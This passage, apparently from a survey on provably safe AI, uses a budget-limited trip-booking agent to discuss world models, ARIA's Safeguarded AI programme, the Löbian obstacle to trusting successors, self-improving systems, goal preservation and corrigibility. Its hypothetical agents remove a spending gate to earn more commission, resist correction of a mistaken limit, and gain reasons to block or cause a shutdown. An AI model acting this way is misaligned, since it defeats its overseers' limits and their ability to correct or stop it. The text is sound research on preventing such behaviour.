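With ε = 0.001, this is about 95 percent for 50 steps and falls with every further step, as it did for the unproved rewrites in the first section.

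An optimizer makes ε hard to know. Suppose the model is wrong about one hotel in a thousand because that hotel hides its fees. An agent that picks hotels at random will seldom book it, but if the hotel pays the agency a commission out of those fees, the agency's agent may book it every time. A past error rate is therefore a poor guide to what a system will do when it gains from the errors. The formula holds only if ε bounds the model's error on the steps this agent will choose.

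### Is such a model possible?

Critics have concentrated on the DNA synthesis machine. Nobody has a complete set of rules for working out whether a new virus would make people ill. In 2022 a research team in Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a "minimal cell", a bacterium with only the genes it needs to survive. A human body, by contrast, has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and an illness can take years to develop. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that Tegmark and Omohundro were asking for something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

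Advocates answer that the rules do exist, at the level of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues see good reason to believe that the best current theories are completely accurate within certain domains, and that a specification could require the system to stay inside those domains. This may well be true, but nobody can calculate the course of an illness from the behaviour of particles. Biologists and engineers instead use approximations suited to one kind of problem, and they usually find out by experiment where each one stops working. A proof that starts from one of these approximations is no more reliable than the approximation itself.

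Even perfect rules would need data to start from. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells. Critics think this problem deserves more attention, since collecting such data is often the hardest part of building a model. When scientists at Google and Harvard mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the organ, they produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data.

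A better reply is that safety doesn't require exact predictions. A cautious model of biology could rely on upper limits, as the cautious model of hotel fees did. One suggestion is to check each protein a DNA sequence codes for, and to refuse the sequence unless the model can rule out that the protein would help a virus enter a human cell. This would require modelling proteins and small patches of cell surface, but not a whole body. The check would be sound, but far from complete because it would also block some useful gene therapies. Supporters admit that it is beyond current science.

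The test also protects against less than the original proposal did. A virus that destroys crops could pass it and still harm people. Dalrymple and colleagues propose something more limited, a synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That seems achievable, because comparing a sequence with a list is ordinary computation. But an optimizer that knows more biology than the people who wrote the list can look for something dangerous that isn't on it. A specification closer to "safe for humans" would leave a capable adversary less room, but it would require biological knowledge that nobody has.

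Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to doubts about world models. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that carry out complicated plans very reliably, which is possible only if accurate models of the world are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker's model only has to be right about the events in one working plan, while a guarantee has to cover everything the attacker might try. The attacker's model might also be a neural network that nobody else can read.

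Hatfield-Dodds objects more broadly that the approach only moves the problem from showing that an AI system is safe to showing that the world model matches reality and that the verification is sound. He would prefer developers to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least lets other people examine those beliefs.

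This is an advantage if the model is small enough to examine. An auditor could read a description of a payment service in an afternoon. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable, since it would amount to a very general AI system. They suggest that the model should instead allow a set of possible behaviours, and that the verifier should check every one. That works when people's choices matter little. But if the question is whether a message will manipulate someone, the set has to include nearly everything a person might do after reading it, so the verifier could approve almost no messages.

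Advocates also recommend a *runtime monitor*, a program that compares what happens with what the model allows and switches to a safe fallback when they differ. For the trip, it could compare the bank statement with the record each evening. It would detect the 20-euro fee and stop further bookings, although the family would already have paid. Monitoring is sensible because the model may be wrong, but it works best when the first error does little damage, and detecting a dangerous virus after its release would be too late.

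Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified systems can compete, because he expects conventional software to do worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning is best at. Tegmark and Omohundro think a network can be converted into code without losing performance. This objection matters less for systems that leave the network unchanged and check its outputs, but they only work on tasks for which someone can write a world model and a specification. Some defenders of guaranteed safe AI would not use it for chatbots, because conversation is too open-ended. They recommend it for electricity grids, supply chains and other areas that people already understand well.

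A less ambitious programme is more plausible, but it gives up part of the original argument, which was about AI systems that can do almost anything. Hatfield-Dodds warns that people can easily turn a system that only gives advice into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. If unverified general systems are cheap and useful, people will probably keep using them alongside the verified ones.

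### Which constraints are easy to state

A formal statement of a spending limit or a rule about memory can come very close to what people mean, because the limit refers to numbers that the gate records and the rule refers to addresses that a processor handles. Dalrymple and colleagues list other examples, including computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time. Physical limits such as a minimum distance between two cars are also easy to state, but the guarantee then depends on the sensors that measure the distance.

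Even a specification that is easy to write can fail to capture what was meant. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, and so does an AI system that persuades an employee to reveal one.

"Do not harm anyone" is hard to formalize for other reasons. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on facts about the person and the world that may have nothing to do with its wording. The designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Reasonable people also disagree about borderline cases of harm. "Do not manipulate" and "do not lie" have similar problems.

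A common remedy is to use a *proxy*, something measurable that usually tracks what people care about. For the family holiday, it could be the hotel's average review. Proxies tend to fail when someone optimizes for them, which is known as Goodhart's law. Reviews are informative while hotels earn them by trying to please guests, but much less so once hotels start buying them. A stronger optimizer therefore needs a more accurate specification.

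It sometimes helps to specify how the whole system should behave instead of its parts. Nobody can formally define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" is fairly clear, and engineers can express it in terms of positions and speeds. The car still has to detect the pedestrian, so the remaining difficulty is whether the recorded positions match the real ones.

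Advocates claim guarantees for both kinds of constraint, with differing confidence. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with cybersecurity, cryptocurrency and privacy, and leaving complex requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" for later. In the same paper, they write that anyone who wants to be sure that an AI system never lies, never escapes and never invents biological weapons should impose those requirements and run only versions that provably obey them. They also imagine high-level contracts that encode basic human values, but they do not formally define a lie or a human value.

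Dalrymple and colleagues are more careful, placing a specification of everything people might want at the top of their scale and describing the easier examples as useful in the near term. They also note that formal definitions of harm exist as theoretical proposals. But one of their possible applications is a household robot that must ensure "no harm comes to humans", and that specification is no easier than the chatbot's.

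### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) outlined a field of research for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that would combine scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs. This led to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, which is testing some of these ideas with a public budget of £59 million.

In 2024 it planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to help build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verified "gatekeeper", much as the trip agent reaches the hotels only through the Airlock.

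The programme has since changed direction. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains why ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a specialised machine learning team. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

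ARIA then dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems under computer control and shifted its main applications towards cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became its technical adviser. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would focus instead on making society more resilient, and would finish at the end of 2027.

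ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. The projects range from containing AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its research and placed Mathematics for Safe AI within a broader area called "Trust Everything, Everywhere". The agency says the original remit continues in full and the change affected no active funding.

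ARIA's stated reasons for the new focus are the speed of AI progress and the poor prospects for international agreement. It does not mention the difficulty of modelling biology or people, but the new focus avoids most of that difficulty. Dalrymple's example in the interview was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and air traffic control now use. A proof about a firewall needs a model of computers and messages, which people designed and can describe exactly. ARIA will do less than it first planned to test the harder claim, that a world model can support strong guarantees about physical systems. The early projects in that area, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, are still going ahead.

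Ammann expects that as AI systems take over more of the proving, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to audit these, such as software that points out edge cases and hidden assumptions. For the trip agent, such a tool might prompt the family to specify whether a fee paid in cash at the front desk counts as spending.

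## Proving that a successor keeps the constraint

Suppose the family settle every such question, and their specification and model are right for this year's trip. The agent then writes an improved version of itself for next summer. Premise 4 requires the spending limit to still hold after this change and every later one.

A successor is useful because it finds hotels and bargains that its parent would have missed. If the parent could predict and check every booking in advance, it would hardly need a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required any solution to meet what they called the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. The parent must be able to trust the successor because of general facts about how it works, without knowing what it will do. Work on this problem is known as Vingean reflection. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026)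 describes it as the study of how agents might justify trusting successors that they cannot fully simulate.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts with software in two parts. One part deals with the outside world, for instance by booking trips, and may do it badly. The other part searches for proofs about the machine itself. It uses axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, what is known about the environment, the resources that computing uses, and the utility function u, which is the formal goal from the first section. The software can contain a description of itself, as a program can print its own text.

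The search produces candidate programs together with proofs, and it looks for a proof of this "target theorem":

u(switch to the candidate at time t) > u(keep running the current program at time t)

Once the machine has a proof, it hands control to the candidate, which may overwrite all the old software.

If the machine keeps its current program, it continues to search and may find a better candidate later, so it has to prove that switching now is better than waiting. For this reason Schmidhuber calls each accepted rewrite globally optimal, relative to the utility function and the axioms. He assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but they also need to be true.

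The rewrite rule also applies to changes to the rule itself. A candidate can replace the proof searcher, but a candidate with a looser standard of proof must first meet the current standard. Schmidhuber adds that a proof of the target theorem also shows that the rewrite is good for all the later rewrites it affects. The machine therefore needs no separate procedure for changing its own rules.

This doesn't make the rule permanent, because a machine would give up proofs if it could prove that it would do better without them. The spending limit lasts only if it is part of u. Even then, if u were the expected enjoyment minus a penalty for overspending, the machine might accept a small risk of overspending in return for better hotels. But Schmidhuber also allows utility functions based on the worst case. Let u be −1 if any outcome that the axioms allow goes over 2,000 euros, and otherwise the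 lowest possible enjoyment on a scale from 0 to 100. A program that keeps the limit then scores at least 0. Its replacement must score higher, so it keeps the limit too, and so does every later version if the axioms are true.

Finding the proofs is very slow. The machine tries proof-generating programs and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of 10⁻²⁰, so the search could take around 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber's optimality result for the search ignores constant factors like this one, although he hopes the machine will later rewrite its searcher to reduce them.

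He suggests that some rewrites would be easy to justify, such as one that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. But finding proofs sooner helps only if acting on them is good. Unless the machine has some other argument, it must trust its own proofs, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that this is surprisingly hard.

### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* uses "tiling" to mean that each agent approves a successor much like itself, the way a pattern repeats across a tiled floor. For the trip agent, let T be a formal system that contains ordinary arithmetic and axioms about hotels and payments. □φ means "T proves φ", and Safe(a) means "action a keeps the total within 2,000 euros".

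The parent takes an action only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule. Starting the successor is itself an action, so the parent needs a proof that this is safe:

1. By reading the successor's code, the parent proves that for every action a, if the successor takes a, then □Safe(a).
2. The parent needs to prove that for every action a, if the successor takes a, then Safe(a).
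3. To get from line 1 to line 2, it would be enough to prove that for every action a, if □Safe(a), then Safe(a).

Line 3 looks harmless. It means only that T's safety proofs are correct, and the parent has relied on such proofs for every booking it has made. The obstacle is Löb's theorem:

If T proves "if □φ, then φ", then T already proves φ.

T can therefore prove line 3 for a particular action only if it already proves that the action is safe. To prove line 3 for all actions, it would have to prove that every action is safe, including booking the 5,000-euro suite. But T also proves that the suite breaks the limit, so T would be inconsistent and could prove anything. The parent can still approve a successor if it checks every booking the successor will make, but the Vingean principle rules this out as a general solution.

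### Why Löb's theorem holds

Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955, in answer to a question from Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. The proof uses a sentence ψ for which T proves

ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)

where → means "if … then" and ↔ means "if and only if". In words, ψ is the sentence "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Besides this self-reference, the proof needs three facts about provability, which Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out:

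- Necessitation: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- Distribution: T proves that if □(A → B), then □A → □B.
- Positive introspection: T proves □A → □□A.

Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then it also proves each of these lines:

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), from the definition of ψ.
2. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 2 by distribution.
4. □ψ → □□ψ, by positive introspection.
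5. □ψ → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □ψ → φ, from line 5 and the supposition.
7. ψ, because line 6 is equivalent to ψ.
8. □ψ, from line 7 by necessitation.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

The argument works for any statement φ. When φ is a false statement such as 0 = 1, "if □φ, then φ" is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

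### A logic that runs out

The family can assume that T is sound, as in assumption A1 for the Airlock's checker. An obvious fix is to give the parent the same assumption as an axiom. Call the original system T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. A parent that reasons in T₁ can then prove line 3 for a successor that reasons in T₀.

An agent that reasons in T₁ can't approve a successor that also reasons in T₁, because Löb's theorem applies to T₁ as well. Designers could define T₂, T₃ and so on, but each successor would still have to use a weaker system than its parent. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀₀ can have a line of 1,000 successors, and the last, which reasons in T₀, can't approve another that does the same. Each successor can also prove less mathematics than its parent. For example, T₁ can prove that T₀ is consistent, but T₀ cannot.

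Starting at an infinite level doesn't help. Logicians can define a system above all the finite levels, but an agent that uses it must give its successor a specific lower level, which will be finite. There are higher infinite levels, but any descending sequence of levels still ends after finitely many steps.

### The constructions of 2013

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to stop the successors' logic from falling below a fixed level. One reverses the order, so that T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂ and so on without end. The simplest version is inconsistent, because T₀ can prove that its own proofs are also valid in T₁. If it trusts T₁, it therefore trusts itself, and Löb's theorem applies again.

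To prevent this, the axiom at each level includes a condition. Under the axiom in Tₙ, whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. An agent can check any particular n by a finite calculation, so it can approve its next successor. But it cannot prove that every n meets the condition, so it cannot move its own proofs up a level.

The drawback is that T₀ can prove that the condition must fail for some n. An agent that uses T₀ therefore believes that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which is false as far as anyone knows. The agent could prove that a program searching for such a contradiction will eventually stop, so it might pay a hotel that promises a refund when the program stops.

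The other construction uses a whole number κ whose value the agent never learns, and counts an action as safe if the limit will hold for the next κ steps. One of its axioms is that if κ is positive, anything the proof system proves about κ is also true of κ − 1. If the successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the parent can therefore conclude that it is safe for κ − 1. Starting the successor takes the parent one step, which brings the total back to κ.

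From outside the system, people can show that the axioms hold for any value of κ, so the agents are safe for as many steps as anyone likes. The agents cannot show this themselves, because they cannot even prove that κ is positive. It is also unclear what κ would mean to an agent doing an ordinary task, such as planning a holiday.

### Permission without truth

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, begins with a simpler case, in which an agent has an assistant that reasons in the same system and only proves theorems. The assistant reports that it has proved a booking safe. Because of Löb's theorem, the agent can't conclude from this report that the booking is safe. The agent has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it knows how the check will turn out.

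Designers could handle this case by letting the agent act on a proof of □Safe(a) as well as a proof of Safe(a). Weaver shows that gaps remain. For example, the agent might prove "either the booking is safe or T proves that it is safe" without being able to prove either half. The booking would be safe in both cases, but the revised rule doesn't permit it.

His solution uses *assertibility*. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. In his system every statement implies that it is assertible, but the rules don't allow inferring a statement from its assertibility. The system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the claim is weaker than saying that the theorems are true. Designers then add a "box rule": once the agent has proved that a statement A is assertible, it may do whatever A would permit.

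The agent can use this rule without proving that it is safe. Weaver proves from outside the system that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible. The drawback is that the agent can no longer assume "A or not A" when A is about assertibility.

Handing over actions is harder, because the parent must vouch for all the successor's decisions in advance. In Weaver's construction, agent number i acts only if it can prove that the action makes success assertible κᵢ times over. "Twice over" means that it is assertible that success is assertible. A parent can add one layer to what its successor proves, so κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on forever. Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, but any finite number of these equations can hold together, so the whole set is consistent. Weaver admits the construction is nonstandard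 and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard solution. He also assumes without proof that his main theorems hold for the extended system.

He also mentions a much simpler option, which is to let the successor prove theorems but not act. In a machine that modifies itself, this could mean keeping the code that acts unchanged and letting the machine rewrite the rest.

### Dropping positive introspection

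Ahrenbach instead tries to prevent the proof of Löb's theorem. He studies logics that philosophers and game theorists use to describe what an agent knows and believes. In the standard versions, an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. If the agent can also reason about self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows. The logics then become inconsistent, because they also contain axioms such as "whatever the agent knows is true".

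Ahrenbach's two logics block line 4 of the proof by dropping positive introspection, so his agents can believe something without believing that they believe it. In one of the logics, an agent believes a statement only if it considers it possible that it knows the statement.

This change is not enough for knowledge. Let λ be the sentence "the agent does not know λ". If the agent knew λ, then λ would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know λ. That sentence is λ, so we have proved λ. By necessitation, the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so it also knows λ, a contradiction. Philosophers call this the paradox of the knower, and it doesn't use positive introspection. Ahrenbach's logics avoid it only if they exclude sentences like λ, but he designed them for agents that can reason about such sentences.

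Ahrenbach's approach also doesn't carry over to proof gates. If T proves a statement, a program can check the proof, and ordinary arithmetic is strong enough to prove that the check succeeds, so designers could drop positive introspection only by making T very weak. Ahrenbach doesn't describe how an agent using his logics would approve a successor.

### Reasoning with probabilities

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggests that agents without complete certainty might avoid the obstacle. He did not show that such agents would trust their successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport prove some first results of this kind in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They say an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance.

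Their agents use *updateless decision theory*, which recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. In situation o, the agent chooses the action a that maximizes

E[ u | "in situation o, I do a" ]

where u is utility and E is the average according to the agent's original beliefs.

Their first theorem assumes that only behaviour affects utility and that the agent chooses its whole policy at once, deciding in advance what it will do in every possible situation. Suppose one policy is for the agent to rewrite itself in April so that it books a cheap room in May. Another is to pretend to rewrite itself in April and then book the cheap room anyway. Both lead to the same behaviour, so they have the same utility, and the agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes rewriting. But this agent has already made all its decisions,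 so it doesn't face the problem of a successor whose choices it can't predict.

An agent that chooses one action at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets 10 dollars if it presses green both times, 5 dollars if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent is 80 percent sure that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 dollars on average, and pressing green is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 dollars. It therefore presses red, although it would earn more by pressing green both times. Such an agent might gain by rewriting itself. The second theorem assumes that these failures never happen, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

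The third theorem replaces it with five others:

- Each self-modification changes only one choice, in some other situation, and cannot force further modifications.
- A modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and then making the forced choice anyway.
- The agent considers every combination of a present action and a later choice. It expects "the later choice from the best combination", even when it knows the choice only by that description, to be worth at least as much as the best combination it can name.
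- It is sure that this later choice is also the one its decision rule would pick.
- It is sure that it will follow its decision rule, although it may not know which action the rule will pick.

The second assumption implies that a modification is worth the same as a particular combination of a present action and a later choice, so it can't be worth more than the best combination. The last three assumptions imply that the agent expects to do at least as well as the best combination without modifying itself, because its later self will make the right choice anyway. The agent therefore never strictly prefers a modification.

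The agent has to know how good its later choice will be, though it doesn't have to know what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing exactly how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The agent also has to reason about its own probabilities, and the framework they mention for doing this consistently is too demanding for any real computer. They present their results as mathematical sketches.

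The theorems are also about agents with no reason to change, since in this model a rewrite never lets an agent do anything it couldn't already do. But the trip agent writes a successor because the new program will be faster or find better hotels. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer a modification may still be indifferent to it, so the theorems don't rule out that it deletes the spending limit.

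*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. That might be enough for a short time, but small errors can add up over many generations.

### A gate that does not need to trust itself

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove, but it doesn't limit what a gate can be built to accept. Suppose the family install a gate that accepts a booking only with a proof in T that the booking is safe. The gate accepts an update only with a proof in T that the new program can make bookings and further updates only under these same two conditions.

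The proof for an update is like line 1 of the obstacle, which the parent can prove by reading the successor's code. Neither the parent nor the gate has to infer that a booking is safe because T proves it is. People outside the system make that inference by assuming that T is sound. Since every booking in every generation has a proof in T, they can conclude that every booking is safe.

The obstacle is therefore serious for an agent that chooses to keep a constraint and must convince itself that each successor is safe. It matters much less when the agent cannot break the constraint, because what it thinks of the gate makes no difference.

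The drawback is that every generation has to use T. If a city introduces a tax that contradicts one of T's axioms, no successor can correct the axiom by itself, because the gate can't distinguish a correction from an attempt to weaken the limit. People would have to approve the change. A successor that has discovered more powerful mathematics would still have to write its safety proofs in T.

The spending limit doesn't need such a gate if every successor has to pay through the three-action booking program, because T can prove that program correct without any statement about what T proves. The obstacle arises when a successor must rely on proofs whose content nobody can predict.

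### Tests instead of proofs

A more practical objection is that most useful changes come without a proof. Suppose developers retrain the agent's network on a better collection of hotel reviews. The new network may well choose better hotels, but nobody knows how to prove that it will. Moser and colleagues showed that any sound gate requiring such a proof will miss infinitely many improvements.

Schmidhuber accepts that his machine has to ignore improvements it cannot prove. He replies that people can't do much either if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful. This is unconvincing, because people improve software all the time by trying a new version and keeping it if it works better.

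*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that does this automatically. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are AI programs that write and change software. In each round the system picks some agents from the archive, and each modifies its own code to create a new agent. The system tests the new agents, adds some to the archive and discards the rest. Because it keeps many agents instead of only the latest, it can explore several lines of development at once. Rewriting an agent is itself a coding task, so the design assumes that agents that get better at coding will also get better at improving themselves.

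Unlike a Gödel machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't guarantee that every accepted change is an improvement. A Gödel machine proves, relative to its axioms, that a rewrite is better than any alternative it might find by waiting. The Darwin Gödel Machine only evaluates agents on a limited set of tests, so an accepted agent may be worse at other tasks, and nothing has been proved about its descendants.

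Tests give even weaker support to a constraint that must never fail. A new trip agent that overspends on 3 trips in 1,000 would still have about a 5 percent chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of staying within budget on 1,000 randomly chosen test trips. This calculation assumes that real trips resemble the test trips, and an agent looking for a way around the limit may behave differently once it finds one.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This measure is closer to the Gödel machine's target theorem, which covers later rewrites too, but it is an estimate rather than a proof.

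In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) require a statistical certificate for each update instead of a proof, and they limit the total risk of error across all updates. For example, developers who accept a 5 percent risk overall could allow 2.5 percent for the first update, 1.25 percent for the second, and half the previous amount for each one after that. The total would never exceed 5 percent, but later updates would need stronger evidence and therefore more testing. The design also separates the search for proposed updates from the tests that confirm them. Wu and colleagues have tried it in numerical and synthetic experiments. Their certificates show only that a program improves on a chosen measure, so a constraint would need separate protection.

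The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change how it maintains its archive or selects parents, and its 2025 paper leaves that ability for future work. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. A successor could then relax the standard for accepting the next successor. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* warns that developers must recheck earlier guarantees whenever this procedure changes, and describes whether safeguards persist over long series of updates as an open question.

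Developers can use tests to choose upgrades and still use proof for the constraint. The travel agency could try many new versions of the trip agent and keep whichever finds the best holidays, as long as those versions cannot rewrite the booking program. A bad upgrade might then spoil the family's holiday, but it could not take them over budget.

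## Whether an agent would keep a constraint it could remove

If the trip agent could rewrite the booking program, whether it would do so depends on what it values. It might rank every trip over 2,000 euros below staying at home, in which case the limit is part of its goals. If it values only the agency's commission, the limit is an obstacle.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) imagines a chief executive who tells a powerful AI system to maximize profits. The system would obey the law only while it expected penalties for breaking it. Hibbard therefore concludes that the designers must include social norms in the system's instructions if it is to respect them.

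### A limit on the average

Designers often state a goal and a limit separately, as a constrained decision problem. The agent looks for the policy, or choice of action for every situation, that

maximizes E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where R is the total reward, C the total cost, d the limit, and E the average, as before.

If C is the money committed and d is 2,000, this condition is weaker than the family's rule. An agent that spends 1,000 euros half the time and 3,000 the other half averages 2,000, so it satisfies the condition but breaks the family's limit on half its trips. An optimizer may prefer to do this. Suppose the best trips for 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 euros score 50, 60 and 90 points for enjoyment. Tossing a coin between the cheapest and the most expensive averages 70 points, more than the 60 for the 2,000-euro trip.

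To express the family's rule, let C be 1 if the total ever goes over 2,000 euros and 0 otherwise, and set d to 0. The average of C is then the probability of overspending, which has to be zero.

Many algorithms replace the limit with a penalty λ for each unit of cost, and maximize E[R] − λE[C]. In this example the right penalty is 0.02 points per euro. The three trips then score 50 − 20 = 30, 60 − 40 = 20 and 90 − 60 = 30, so the agent never chooses the 2,000-euro trip. The agent loses points for overspending but is not forbidden to do it. λ also measures how much the agent would gain from a looser limit, so raising the permitted average by 100 euros would raise its best average score by 2 points.

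Removing a limit cannot lower the best achievable reward, because every policy that was available before still is. An agent that judges changes to itself only by R therefore loses nothing by removing the limit, apart from the effort of removing it, and gains whenever the limit rules out a policy with a higher reward than any it allows.

### Why agents tend to keep their goals

Fifteen years before he and Tegmark proposed provably safe hardware, Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their goals unless designers counteract the tendency. An agent that wants to win at chess expects to win less often if its goal changes, so it judges the change to be bad by its current goal. In a later summary, *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he describes a few exceptions, such as a system that has become very poor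 and might accept payment to promote a marketer's products.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. In their model, the agent chooses an action at each step and can also choose the policy or utility function that it will use from then on. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent maximizes

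u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. They compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Its best move is to adopt a function that gives everything a utility of 1. A hedonistic trip agent would stop caring about both the holiday and the budget.
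- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts that its present policy will keep making the choices. It expects a rewrite to make no difference, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A realistic agent also judges the future by its present utility function, but it takes into account how its rewritten self would act. If a rewrite made it satisfied with any hotel, it would book worse hotels, so it rejects the rewrite.

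The theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent's policy is optimal so far, and it considers a new policy that would choose a worse action after some observation. Because the agent thinks every observation has some chance of occurring, adopting the new policy would lower its expected utility, so it keeps the old one.

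The theorem assumes that the agent's utility and beliefs depend only on what happens in the world, not on the rewrites themselves. It also assumes that the agent chooses perfectly and knows exactly what each rewrite would do, which sets aside the difficulty of proving that a successor is safe. The result covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, and it doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the observations that its utility function evaluates.

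Realistic agents can still make harmless rewrites, such as speeding up a calculation, so designers don't have to punish self-modification. But Everitt and colleagues warn that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build hedonistic or ignorant agents instead.

### Inside the goals or outside them

Suppose a realistic trip agent gives the lowest possible utility to any trip over 2,000 euros. A rewrite that led it to overspend would score badly, so the agent keeps the limit without anyone forcing it to. (If it maximizes an average, it may still accept a small risk of overspending, as the Gödel machine might.)

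Now suppose the agent values only commission, and the booking program imposes the limit from outside. The best trip within the limit earns the agent 120 euros, and the best trip without it earns 400. If the agent can remove the booking program, it can gain up to 280 euros by doing so. The theorem protects this agent's interest in commission just as it protected the other agent's limit. A gate avoids this problem only if the agent cannot change it.

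Even when the limit is part of the agent's goals, goal preservation has a disadvantage, because it also protects mistakes. If the family typed a limit of 20,000 instead of 2,000, a realistic agent would resist the correction, since the lower limit would rule out trips that score well by its present goals. Researchers have therefore concentrated on the constraint that the agent should let people correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with such interventions despite its default reasons to resist them.

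A corrigible superintelligence would accept constraints that it could overcome. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers three reasons it might. The system could truly value accepting them, but producing an agent with the right values is the original problem. Its architecture could make resistance impossible, although nobody has demonstrated this for a system that capable. Or it could conclude through its own reasoning that keeping people's trust is useful. This last reason sounds like an incentive, and it would last only as long as the trust was worth more to the agent than what it gave up to keep it.

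### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign that it had turned against people. This gives little protection if the AI has a reason to interfere with the detonator, so he looked for a way to make the AI indifferent to the detonation.

Suppose the trip agent has a stop button. The agent takes a first action a, the family press the button or don't, and the agent then acts again. Utility function U_N scores normal trip planning, and U_S rewards stopping safely. Planning is worth 70 on average and stopping is worth 5. An agent that simply switched from U_N to U_S when the family pressed the button would lose 65, so it would have a reason to prevent the press. If stopping were worth 90, it would have a reason to cause it.

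Soares and colleagues examined a version of Armstrong's method that adds a correction f(a):

U = U_N if nobody presses the button
U = U_S + f(a) if someone does
f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

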